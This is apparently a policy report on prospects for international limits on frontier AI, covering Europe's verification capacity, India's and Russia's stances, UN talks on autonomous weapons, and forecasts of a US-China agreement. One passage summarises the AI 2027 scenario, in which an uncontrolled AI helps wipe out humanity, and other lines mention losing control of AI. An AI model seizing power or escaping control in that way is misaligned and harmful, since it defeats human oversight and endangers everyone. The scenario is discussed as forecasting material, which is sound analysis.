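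Testing can show what a model does when given a task, but it can't verify that the developer is obeying a limit, because the developer may have a better model hidden in another data centre. Skill in testing would help most with an agreement that tied restrictions to dangerous abilities, like Wagman's pact based on warning signs. For an agreement on compute, governments would mainly need engineers who understand chips and networks.

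European states have developed ways to verify other countries' treaties before. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect nuclear tests from seismic records. Their work led to the worldwide monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The network has detected every North Korean test, but the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it.

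From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device that would measure radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it matched what the warhead's owner had declared. The sealed systems proposed for checking data centres rely on the same idea of verifying a declaration without exposing secrets. A similar European project for AI could start now, without waiting for the United States or China, though China might not trust equipment from a close American ally unless Chinese engineers had helped to build it.

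### Brussels, London and Paris

Europe has no single position on AI. The Commission wants binding rules at home and a global pact. In September von der Leyen promised to bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026)). After Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and had not worked out what it would do if a company couldn't show that a system was under control. Members of the European Parliament were also divided, and Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports sceptics' point that most leading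 developers are outside Europe.

Britain is outside the EU and has no general AI law. It signed the Council of Europe convention but joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. It relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, which keeps it close to the American laboratories but gives it little leverage over a company that stops cooperating.

France has to follow the AI Act, but in 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in trying to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the law, partly to protect Mistral. It also played down catastrophic risk at its Paris summit. But France called the September Security Council meeting on losing control of AI, so its government may be growing more worried, or may simply want a leading part in the diplomacy. The EU can't commit France to anything on nuclear weapons or most other military matters. An agreement on military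 AI that included Europe would need France and the UK to sign for themselves.

### With a deal and without one

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, the EU could do the most to extend it to other countries. It could ban the sale in Europe of models trained in breach of the agreement. A company that moved to a country outside the agreement would then lose its European customers, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. The EU would probably need a new law to do this, because the AI Act lets the Commission act against a model's risks but not against its developer's breach of a foreign treaty.

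ASML could help with verification. It knows who bought its EUV machines and sends engineers to service them, and the machines are far harder to hide than chips. Inspectors could use those records and the factories' production data to estimate how many advanced chips the world had made, then compare that with the number governments had declared. China's DUV machines would be harder to account for, since many make ordinary chips. If an agreement allowed China to buy better machines in return for restraint, the Dutch government would have to license the sales.

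If the United States and China both decided to race, Europe would lose most of its influence over them. Each could compensate its companies for lost European sales or move the important work into military projects, which the AI Act exempts. Europe could slow both countries by withholding ASML's engineers and chipmaking machines, but existing machines would keep producing chips for a while, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off American parts, AI models or military support. A European government seems unlikely to take that risk unless it is convinced that a catastrophe is close.

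European evaluators could still test any model that was on sale or free to download, including Chinese open-weight models. They wouldn't see the most dangerous systems, but good public evidence that models were getting harder to control might persuade a government that had underestimated the danger.

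## India's and Russia's roles

Neither India nor Russia could win a race to superintelligence today, so the United States and China could start an agreement without them, but it might not last. India is becoming a major site for data centres and often speaks for poorer countries. Russia has a Security Council veto and has spent years resisting binding rules on military AI.

### India between the powers

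India tries to stay on working terms with several rival powers, a policy diplomats call multi-alignment. It belongs to the Quad, a security group with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China. It buys oil and weapons from Russia and AI chips from American companies. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American coalition on chip supply chains. A few days later it abstained on a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire in Ukraine, according to News On AIR's *India abstains in UNGA on draft resolution calling for unconditional ceasefire* (2026). The United States and China also abstained, so India didn't have to choose between them.

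India's government mainly wants cheap computing power, AI models that work in Indian languages, and more say for developing countries in international AI rules. The IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, offers researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. Not all of these are H100s, but even if they were, they would equal only about 6% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China.

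American companies are investing far more. In late 2025 Google said it would spend $15 billion on AI infrastructure in India, and Microsoft $17.5 billion. India therefore depends on Washington's goodwill, which has varied. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including India, but not to 18 close allies. Trump dropped the rule that May. A US-India trade statement in February 2026 promised more trade in AI chips, and India isn't on November's list of countries where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. But the order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models gave India the same reason to worry that it gave Europe.

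### The Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country. The summit's declaration covers skills, access to AI resources, social inclusion, energy efficiency, scientific research, economic growth and trustworthy AI. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, China and Britain.

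India got both China and the United States to sign its declaration, which the hosts in Seoul and Paris had not managed. China stayed out of the Seoul text, and the United States stayed out of the Paris one. The United States signed India's declaration in the same week that Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because everything in the declaration is voluntary. It contains no limits on what anyone may build, no risk thresholds like those discussed in Seoul, no warning of catastrophe like the one in the Bletchley declaration, and nothing on military AI. Companies made separate commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

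The number of signatories had roughly tripled since the Bletchley summit, but this reflects India's skill as a host more than the prospects for restraint. Still, India could be a useful go-between, because both Washington and Beijing are willing to sign a joint text under its leadership.

### Equal rules and frozen ranks

India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best guide to what it would reject in an AI agreement. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a bomb before 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up weapons that five other members may keep. Indian officials have called this nuclear apartheid. In October 2026 India again asked for a "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" framework for nuclear disarmament (Times of Oman, *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN*, 2026).

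India has accepted strict rules that apply to everyone. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows no member to keep such weapons, and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2009. The New Indian Express' *India urges global vigilance over transfer of sensitive weapons technology* (2026) reports that India still supports "full, effective, and non-discriminatory" implementation of both the chemical and the biological conventions. But equal treatment isn't its only concern. India has refused to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which also treats all its members alike, because it wants to keep its nuclear weapons.

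A ceiling on training compute might put India at a disadvantage, even though every country would face the same limit. The draft treaty to halt AI development would leave existing models in use, so American and Chinese companies could keep models stronger than any that an Indian company could legally train. For India, the date of the agreement would work much like the 1967 cut-off in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India also wouldn't be on the draft's Executive Council, which would start with two members.

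### What India could do to a deal

Whether an agreement needs India depends on where it sets the limit. At the speed used earlier, 38,000 H100s working together would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours. India's chips are slower on average and belong to many providers, but even a tenth of that computing power would reach the limit in about eight days. A halt at that level would therefore need India almost from the beginning. India could probably join later under Plan A's rising ceiling, because Indian companies are short of both chips and experience in frontier training.

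India could weaken an AI agreement by hosting work that the signatories had banned. American companies will own many of the largest Indian data centres, and the US government can regulate those companies, which reduces this risk. The resale of AI hardware is harder to control. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 9,000 chips.

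India might also encourage other developing countries to refuse a deal they thought unfair. It is willing to be isolated, and in November 2026 it and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution on regional arms control that 180 states supported, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Pakistan co-sponsored the resolution, and India has long objected to regional limits that would bind India and Pakistan but not China.

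In return for joining an agreement, India would probably want chips, access to the best models and a seat on any decision-making body. It has received special terms before. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, to allow civilian sales to India even though India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its military ones closed. A similar deal for AI would give India chips for data centres that inspectors could visit. Civilian and military uses would be harder to separate, though, because the same data centre can train a chatbot and then do military work. India would also want guarantees against a Chinese veto, because China has blocked it from becoming a full member of the Suppliers Group since 2016.

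### Russia under sanctions

For Russia, 9,000 advanced chips would have been a large number. Its national AI strategy, as revised in 2024, aims for supercomputers with a combined speed of one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, by 2030. About 2,500 H100s could reach that total at the speed per chip used above, though more would be needed if the strategy assumes more precise arithmetic.

Western sanctions have barred Russia from buying leading AI chips since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. TSMC also stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed, and Russia's own factories are many generations behind. Smugglers supply some of the missing chips at high prices. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, and the technology company Yandex train language models, but neither competes with the American and Chinese leaders. Other Russian companies build on Chinese models,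 as T-Bank did with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

Shortages of compute matter less on the battlefield. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used AI to find and choose targets. It ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module sold for robots and cameras, which no proposed limit on training compute would affect. Russia also has a strong reason to keep drones that can finish an attack on their own, because jamming can cut the link to their operators. Armies could therefore find a promise of human control harder to keep in wartime than in peacetime.

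Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Since then Russia has concentrated on avoiding dependence on the West for AI. In January 2025 Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Russia also signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Russia needs Chinese electronics and models but, apart from energy and experience of drone warfare, has much less to offer in return.

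In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance. It favours a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty, and better access to AI for developing countries. India, Russia and China could all accept it because it doesn't call for any of them to restrict anything. Russia's support for the UN's role doesn't extend to weapons, where it argues that existing international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, is enough.

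### How one state can block a text

The main talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, weapons that no great power much wanted. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

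Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule. The rule also affects texts that pass, because supporters have to remove whatever a potential objector dislikes until that state can accept the text.

In 2023, governments asked the convention's expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

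A review conference in Geneva that November had to decide what came next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for a legally binding protocol was weakened during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a plan to negotiate the protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the supporters proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could quite explain. At about two on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, and left open whether it would be binding. Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

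The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write this instrument, again by consensus. Governments will not decide whether to make it binding until they have drafted it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss chair called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports.

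Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker deal to Russia's opposition. Løvold blames the United States as well, though the final meetings were closed and some details come from delegates in the corridors. Neither account names India among the objectors. The United States held that voluntary norms were better than a treaty. That same week, Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, so Washington seems to object more to binding rules than to the principle of human involvement.

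States use a veto when it suits them. Pakistan, which has long blocked talks on nuclear bomb material, told the Geneva conference that its decision would determine the convention's credibility.

### The General Assembly votes

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons aren't binding. The table shows the Assembly's final votes, except that India's votes on the two 2025 resolutions it supported are from the committee stage a month earlier.

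| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | India | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against | Against | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Against | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | For | Against | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | For | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Not among the nine against | Against | Against |

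Of the three, only Russia opposed every text. In 2023 it said that the resolution on autonomous weapons sought to undermine the existing convention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia has a veto in that convention. China abstained on autonomous weapons in all three years.

The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later under Trump, when its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

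India moved the other way, but this may mean less than it seems, because India can support talks about AI weapons and still reject the treaty that results. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons only asks governments to finish preparing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this a modest approach. India abstained on two of the resolution's paragraphs, according to the United Nations voting record. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) explains that India voted for the resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs because it doesn't accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict.

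A state may vote against a resolution without rejecting everything in it. The 2025 resolution on nuclear command demands human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had all promised this in 2022, but they voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). They may have disliked its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or not wanted the Assembly to make demands about their arsenals. Russia's vote against it is more worrying because Russia had made no such promise.

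In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The next month, the review conference failed to launch treaty negotiations.

### Going round the veto

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997 after the same convention had produced only weak restrictions. The resulting treaty bans anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined it.

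As an invented example, suppose a treaty's strength can range from 0 to 10, and 127 states would accept a strength of 8 but one would accept only 2. Consensus would produce a treaty of strength 2 that covers all 128 states. If the 127 left and wrote their own treaty, it would have a strength of 8 but wouldn't cover the state that refused. Multiplying each treaty's strength by the share of the world's weapons it covers gives a rough comparison. The separate treaty does better if the state outside it has less than three-quarters of the weapons.

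Bypassing the veto may well be worthwhile for autonomous weapons, which dozens of countries could build. Frontier AI is different because the United States and China have about 82% of the compute added since 2022. By the same measure, a treaty of strength 8 that both countries refused would score 1.4, while a treaty of strength 2 that everyone accepted would score 2.

### A deal with or without Russia

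A US-China limit on frontier AI wouldn't need Russia at first, and Russia couldn't block a deal between two governments the way it can block UN texts. But the limit on training would have to be fairly high for Russia to be left out. Russia probably has more than 1,000 H100s, and 1,000 would be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

Russia would matter much more to an agreement on military AI. It has more nuclear warheads than any other country, so a rule on human control of nuclear weapons would not cover the largest arsenal unless Russia joined. It could also veto any attempt to extend a US-China deal through the Security Council.

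A state can damage an agreement it never joined, as Russia has with the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty since the end of 2025 because they fear a Russian invasion. According to the United Nations, all five had already abstained when a General Assembly committee voted to support the treaty, and Russia cast the only vote against. A ban on autonomous weapons would put Russia's neighbours in the same position. Poland also abstained on the 2025 resolution about those weapons.

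Russia could also help a party cheat. If inspectors were watching every large site in China, Beijing might be tempted to hide chips in Siberia, where electricity is cheap and inspectors would have no right to go. There is no evidence of such a plan, but an agreement that tracked chips only on American and Chinese territory would not prevent it.

Russia would want major concessions in return for its cooperation, most likely relief from sanctions, access to chips and recognition as an equal of the United States and China. It might also insist on linking AI to older disputes, such as the one over American missile defences. The United States would find it hard to supply chips that Russia might use to guide weapons in Ukraine, and European governments would object to lifting sanctions for the sake of an AI deal.

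China has the best means of influencing Russia. It could withhold the electronics and open-weight models that Russian developers use, and a deal that stopped Chinese companies from publishing stronger models would slow Russian AI development even if Russia didn't agree to it. But China has kept supplying Russia with components throughout the war in Ukraine despite Western pressure. To use this influence, it would have to care more about an AI agreement than it has about Western objections to the war.

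## Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

Most of the main published forecasts of AI agreements concern the United States and China, and none depends on India or Russia taking part. They range from a 9% chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 to a 71% chance of a signed AI treaty by 2040. Some of that spread comes from the dates and wording of the questions. Much of the rest probably comes from structural assumptions, which are premises about the players, their payoffs, their power or their information that a forecaster fixes before estimating anything.

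### Published probabilities

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the chances of future events. The question on the site that comes closest to covering a real limit on AI is "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" In early June 2026, 144 forecasters put the chance at 9%. That forecast predates the July disclosures of incidents, the calls for pacing and the Washington summit, so it may be out of date. It is also unclear from the question's title whether an unverified promise by the two presidents would count.

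Two older Metaculus questions cover any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be bound by the treaty. In July 2025, forecasters put the probability of this at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later, the 2030 and 2035 forecasts had fallen to 16% and 25%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of related questions. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* only requires the US and China to sign.

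Signing a treaty is easier than ratifying it, so it makes sense that signing has higher probabilities. Jimmy Carter signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. The fall in the signing forecasts during 2025 is harder to interpret. Trump's return to office may have made forecasters more pessimistic, but there were only about 20 of them, so a few new forecasters could have shifted the result. The word "monitors" is also broad, since a treaty that required each government to report AI incidents to the other might qualify without limiting anything.

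Prediction markets let people bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. In March 2026, Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033. Manifold uses play money, and only nine people had traded. The market's rules are strict about enforcement but don't require China to take part. An American-led coalition would qualify if it adopted a moratorium and committed to enforcing it against everyone else, so the 23% includes outcomes that few people would call an agreement between rivals.

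A market price can also be meaningless. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) is about whether the official dialogue will commit both countries to a specific shared safety test by the end of 2027. The price was 25%, but nobody had placed a bet. The automated system that generated the question put the chance at 7%.

Other forecasts concern steps that governments could take without China. Metaculus' question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* requires at least three G7 countries to join such a body. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release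 on safety grounds by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

| Outcome | Source | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement to limit frontier AI development | Metaculus | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |
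| US and China party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Metaculus | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Such a treaty signed by both | Metaculus | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| Such a treaty signed by both | Metaculus | August 2025 | 26 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 |
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI, possibly without China | Manifold | March 2026 | 9 traders | 23% by the end of 2033 |
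| US-China statement on a shared safety benchmark | Manifold | April 2026 | No traders | 25% by the end of 2027 |
| New AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members | Metaculus | July 2026 | 86 | 35% before 2029 |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Expert panel | 50% by 2030 |

These forecasts cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as yearly rates. If an agreement were equally likely every year, 9% before 2029 would be about 3.6% a year. The 16% chance that both countries are party to a treaty by 2030 would be 3.9% a year, and Manifold's 23% would be 3.3%. These three rates are similar partly by luck, since the forecasts are for different outcomes. The August 2025 forecast for signing a treaty by 2030 comes to 6.6% a year, and the one for a new safety organisation to about 16%.

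### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) received 362 responses to a survey on AI and world order between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed international AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fully fragmented to fully coherent (100). Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% chose a score in the fragmented half and the median was 29. The score measures overall coherence rather than the probability of a treaty, so someone could give a 29 because they expected a strong deal between Washington and Beijing and disorder everywhere else.

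CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has a precise question about the likelihood of an AI treaty. The treaty must be multilateral, be in force by 2035, place binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI, and have verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. This definition excludes political commitments and unratified treaties, but it also excludes a treaty between only the United States and China. Respondents could answer only on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

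Respondents also judged which actor would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged, and they most often named a US-China bilateral agreement. Even a respondent who put the chance of any framework at 1% could have given that answer. Brandt and Segal themselves call a US-China agreement a dim prospect.

The CFR survey asked experts to rate how much each of several events would affect AI governance if it happened. More than 70% expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent. CFR's summary of the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, overstates this finding by reporting that more than 70% consider such an accident the most likely trigger for change. The ratings don't show that respondents thought an accident likelier than other triggers.

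The sample was also lopsided, with 84% of the respondents who gave their details in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Respondents disagreed about how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, with 46% expecting two or three and 54% expecting dozens. Among respondents aged 65 and over, who made up 41% of those who gave their age, only 32% expected two or three. A forecaster who expects dozens of frontier developers will think a deal between two governments matters much less.

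Predictions just before the September summit in Washington were mostly pessimistic. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Goddard (2026), in *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, reported that a former Trump administration official told Politico "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" and doubted there ever would be. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

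Campbell's forecast came closest, since the leaders agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. The former official's remark is hard to judge because it depends on what "deal" means. It was right if a deal means a grand bargain, but wrong if a channel for warnings counts.

### How well people predict geopolitics

Experts have a poor record of forecasting political events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, which is a reason to doubt confident claims about AI treaties in 2035.

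From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. The most accurate 2% became known as superforecasters, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that their accuracy on geopolitics persisted, so it was not just luck. But most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year.

Good Judgment Open, a public website that grew out of that work, hosted a 2025 question on when a US-China agreement would occur. The 25 people who answered it ended up giving a 51% chance to the period in which the agreement occurred and 35% to the following eight weeks. They favored the correct period, but one question can't show whether events they consider 51% likely happen about half the time.

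Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters and specialists both did so in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, although the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and comfortably beat educated members of the public. It isn't clear whether this mistake would make estimates of the likelihood of agreements too high or too low, because faster progress could alarm governments into talks or leave them too little time to respond to cheating.

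AI systems are now strong forecasters. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result of a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Newer systems have gone further, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions one that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. A bot can build a record there by making thousands of bets that settle within weeks, but nobody has a record of forecasting verified limits on AI.

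### The rivalry in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. AI begins to automate AI research, and both countries soon treat the technology as decisive. China pools its new chips in a single zone with about 10% of the world's AI compute, comparable to one top American laboratory (TBPN Digest, 2025). It also steals an advanced American model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks.

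The story has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing and its AI eventually helps wipe out humanity. In the other, the leading American project slows down, builds AI it can control, and still wins. In both, the United States and China make a deal, but only after they have superhuman AI, which does much of the bargaining. A forecasting question about whether the two countries will sign an AI treaty by 2030 could therefore resolve "yes" even in the ending where neither showed restraint.

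An early agreement is very unlikely in a scenario that assumes only two countries matter, the winner takes nearly everything and a lead of months is decisive. The scenario's estimate of China's compute is close to Epoch AI's figure for 2026. But there is no good public evidence that China has combined its AI work into a single project, and 600,000 Nvidia chips are in storage in Hong Kong, where a government in an all-out race would be very unlikely to leave them.

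The scenario's speed was also a minority view. In a survey published by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective compute, would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those figures look low after the acceleration Amodei described in September 2026, but faster progress doesn't by itself show that the scenario is right about geopolitics.

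*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, is a recommendation, so the deal in it isn't evidence that the group now thinks a deal is likely.

Different assumptions lead to very different scenarios. In a scenario of slower AI progress by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, major incidents are rare and countries move towards a voluntary framework on biosecurity. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute made this dependence on assumptions explicit in a workshop on AI risk. According to Metaculus, the organisers first described four possible worlds in 2030, and forecasters then estimated probabilities within them. Such an estimate is useful only alongside the probability of the world it assumes. If a world has a 10% chance of occurring and an agreement has a 40% chance within it, that world adds only 4 percentage points to the overall probability of an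 agreement.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run governments and AI companies. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, and challenges to the agreements' robustness also recurred. The sessions are weak evidence about real governments, because players face no voters or generals and lose nothing if a deal goes wrong.

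Forecasts of an AI treaty by 2035 also depend on assumptions about wider politics, including whether there will be a war over Taiwan, even if the forecaster hasn't considered them. For the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), nearly 450 strategists and forecasters described the world they expected in ten years, and the resulting picture includes a war over Taiwan and a declining multilateral system. In the CFR survey, 53% of respondents thought a US-China conflict would fragment AI governance.

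### From assumptions to a probability

Crowds have trouble forecasting big policy questions, so researchers often break the questions into smaller ones. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, used smaller questions to track three scenarios for US-China technology tensions. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters likewise assessed specific measures for building confidence between nuclear rivals.

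A forecaster can estimate the chance of an agreement by dividing it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose two people estimate the chance that the United States and China will sign a verified limit on frontier AI before 2030. One thinks racing is the dominant strategy, and the other thinks the rivalry is a trust game. All the inputs are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

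| | Racing dominates | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments want limits | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Both accept verification | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| They agree on terms and sign | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of a signed limit** | **1.8%** | **12.5%** |
| Both keep it | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Chance of a limit that is signed and kept** | **0.7%** | **8.75%** |

The forecasters never differ by much more than a factor of three on any step, but their estimates of the chance that a limit will be signed differ by a factor of seven, and their estimates of the chance that one will be kept differ by a factor of 12.

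Roussel and colleagues' race model shows how a structural assumption could produce the first input. In their main example, each of two equal rivals will pause if the other does, provided it puts the harm from losing control above 1.59 times the value of a safe win. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how governments judge that harm and treats every level from 0 to 5 times the value of a safe win as equally likely. The chance that one government's estimate is above 1.59 is 68%, and the chance that both are is 0.68 × 0.68, or about 46%. If racing adds a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the threshold rises to 2.93 and the chance that both estimates are above it falls to 17%. Two forecasters who disagree only about how dangerous racing is could therefore arrive at roughly 0.5 and 0.15.

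The later steps depend more on what inspectors would see, how hard each side bargains over terms, and how quickly each could respond to a breakout by the other. A forecaster who is sure that racing is the dominant strategy shouldn't automatically assign a low probability to every step, because good monitoring can make an agreement stable even in a prisoner's dilemma.

The first step is the hardest at present. Even Scher and colleagues, who drafted an agreement to halt AI development, say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

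Few people are certain which game the countries are playing. Someone who gives 70% credence to the racing view and 30% to the trust game should combine the two results:

0.7 × 1.8% + 0.3 × 12.5% = 5.0%

The corresponding chance that a limit is signed and kept is 3.1%. Most of the probability in both figures comes from the trust game, although this forecaster thinks that game is probably the wrong description.

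### Steps that move together

Each set of inputs should be multiplied separately before the results are averaged, because the steps aren't independent. If both governments turn out to want limits, the rivalry is more likely to be a trust game, so the remaining steps are more likely too. Averaging the inputs first would miss this. It would give 0.255 for wanting limits, 0.36 for verification and 0.43 for signing, and a result of 3.9% instead of 5.0%.

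A single forecaster can make the same error. Someone might set the probability of verification at 0.5 because governments in general accept intrusive inspections about half the time, but governments that already want a limit should be more willing to accept them. If the trust-game forecaster raised verification to 0.7 and signing to 0.8 for this reason, the chance of a signed limit would rise from 12.5% to 28%.

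The probability of the first step also depends on an unstated assumption about how correlated the two governments' decisions are. If each has a 40% chance of wanting limits and they decide independently, the chance that both want them is 16%. If each wants limits exactly when the other does, the chance is 40%.

Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to come out low, because people rarely give any step a probability close to 100%. Seven steps at 80% each have a combined probability of 21%. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee, and calculated that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. The stages weren't independent, since surviving the early ones was evidence that he would survive the later ones.

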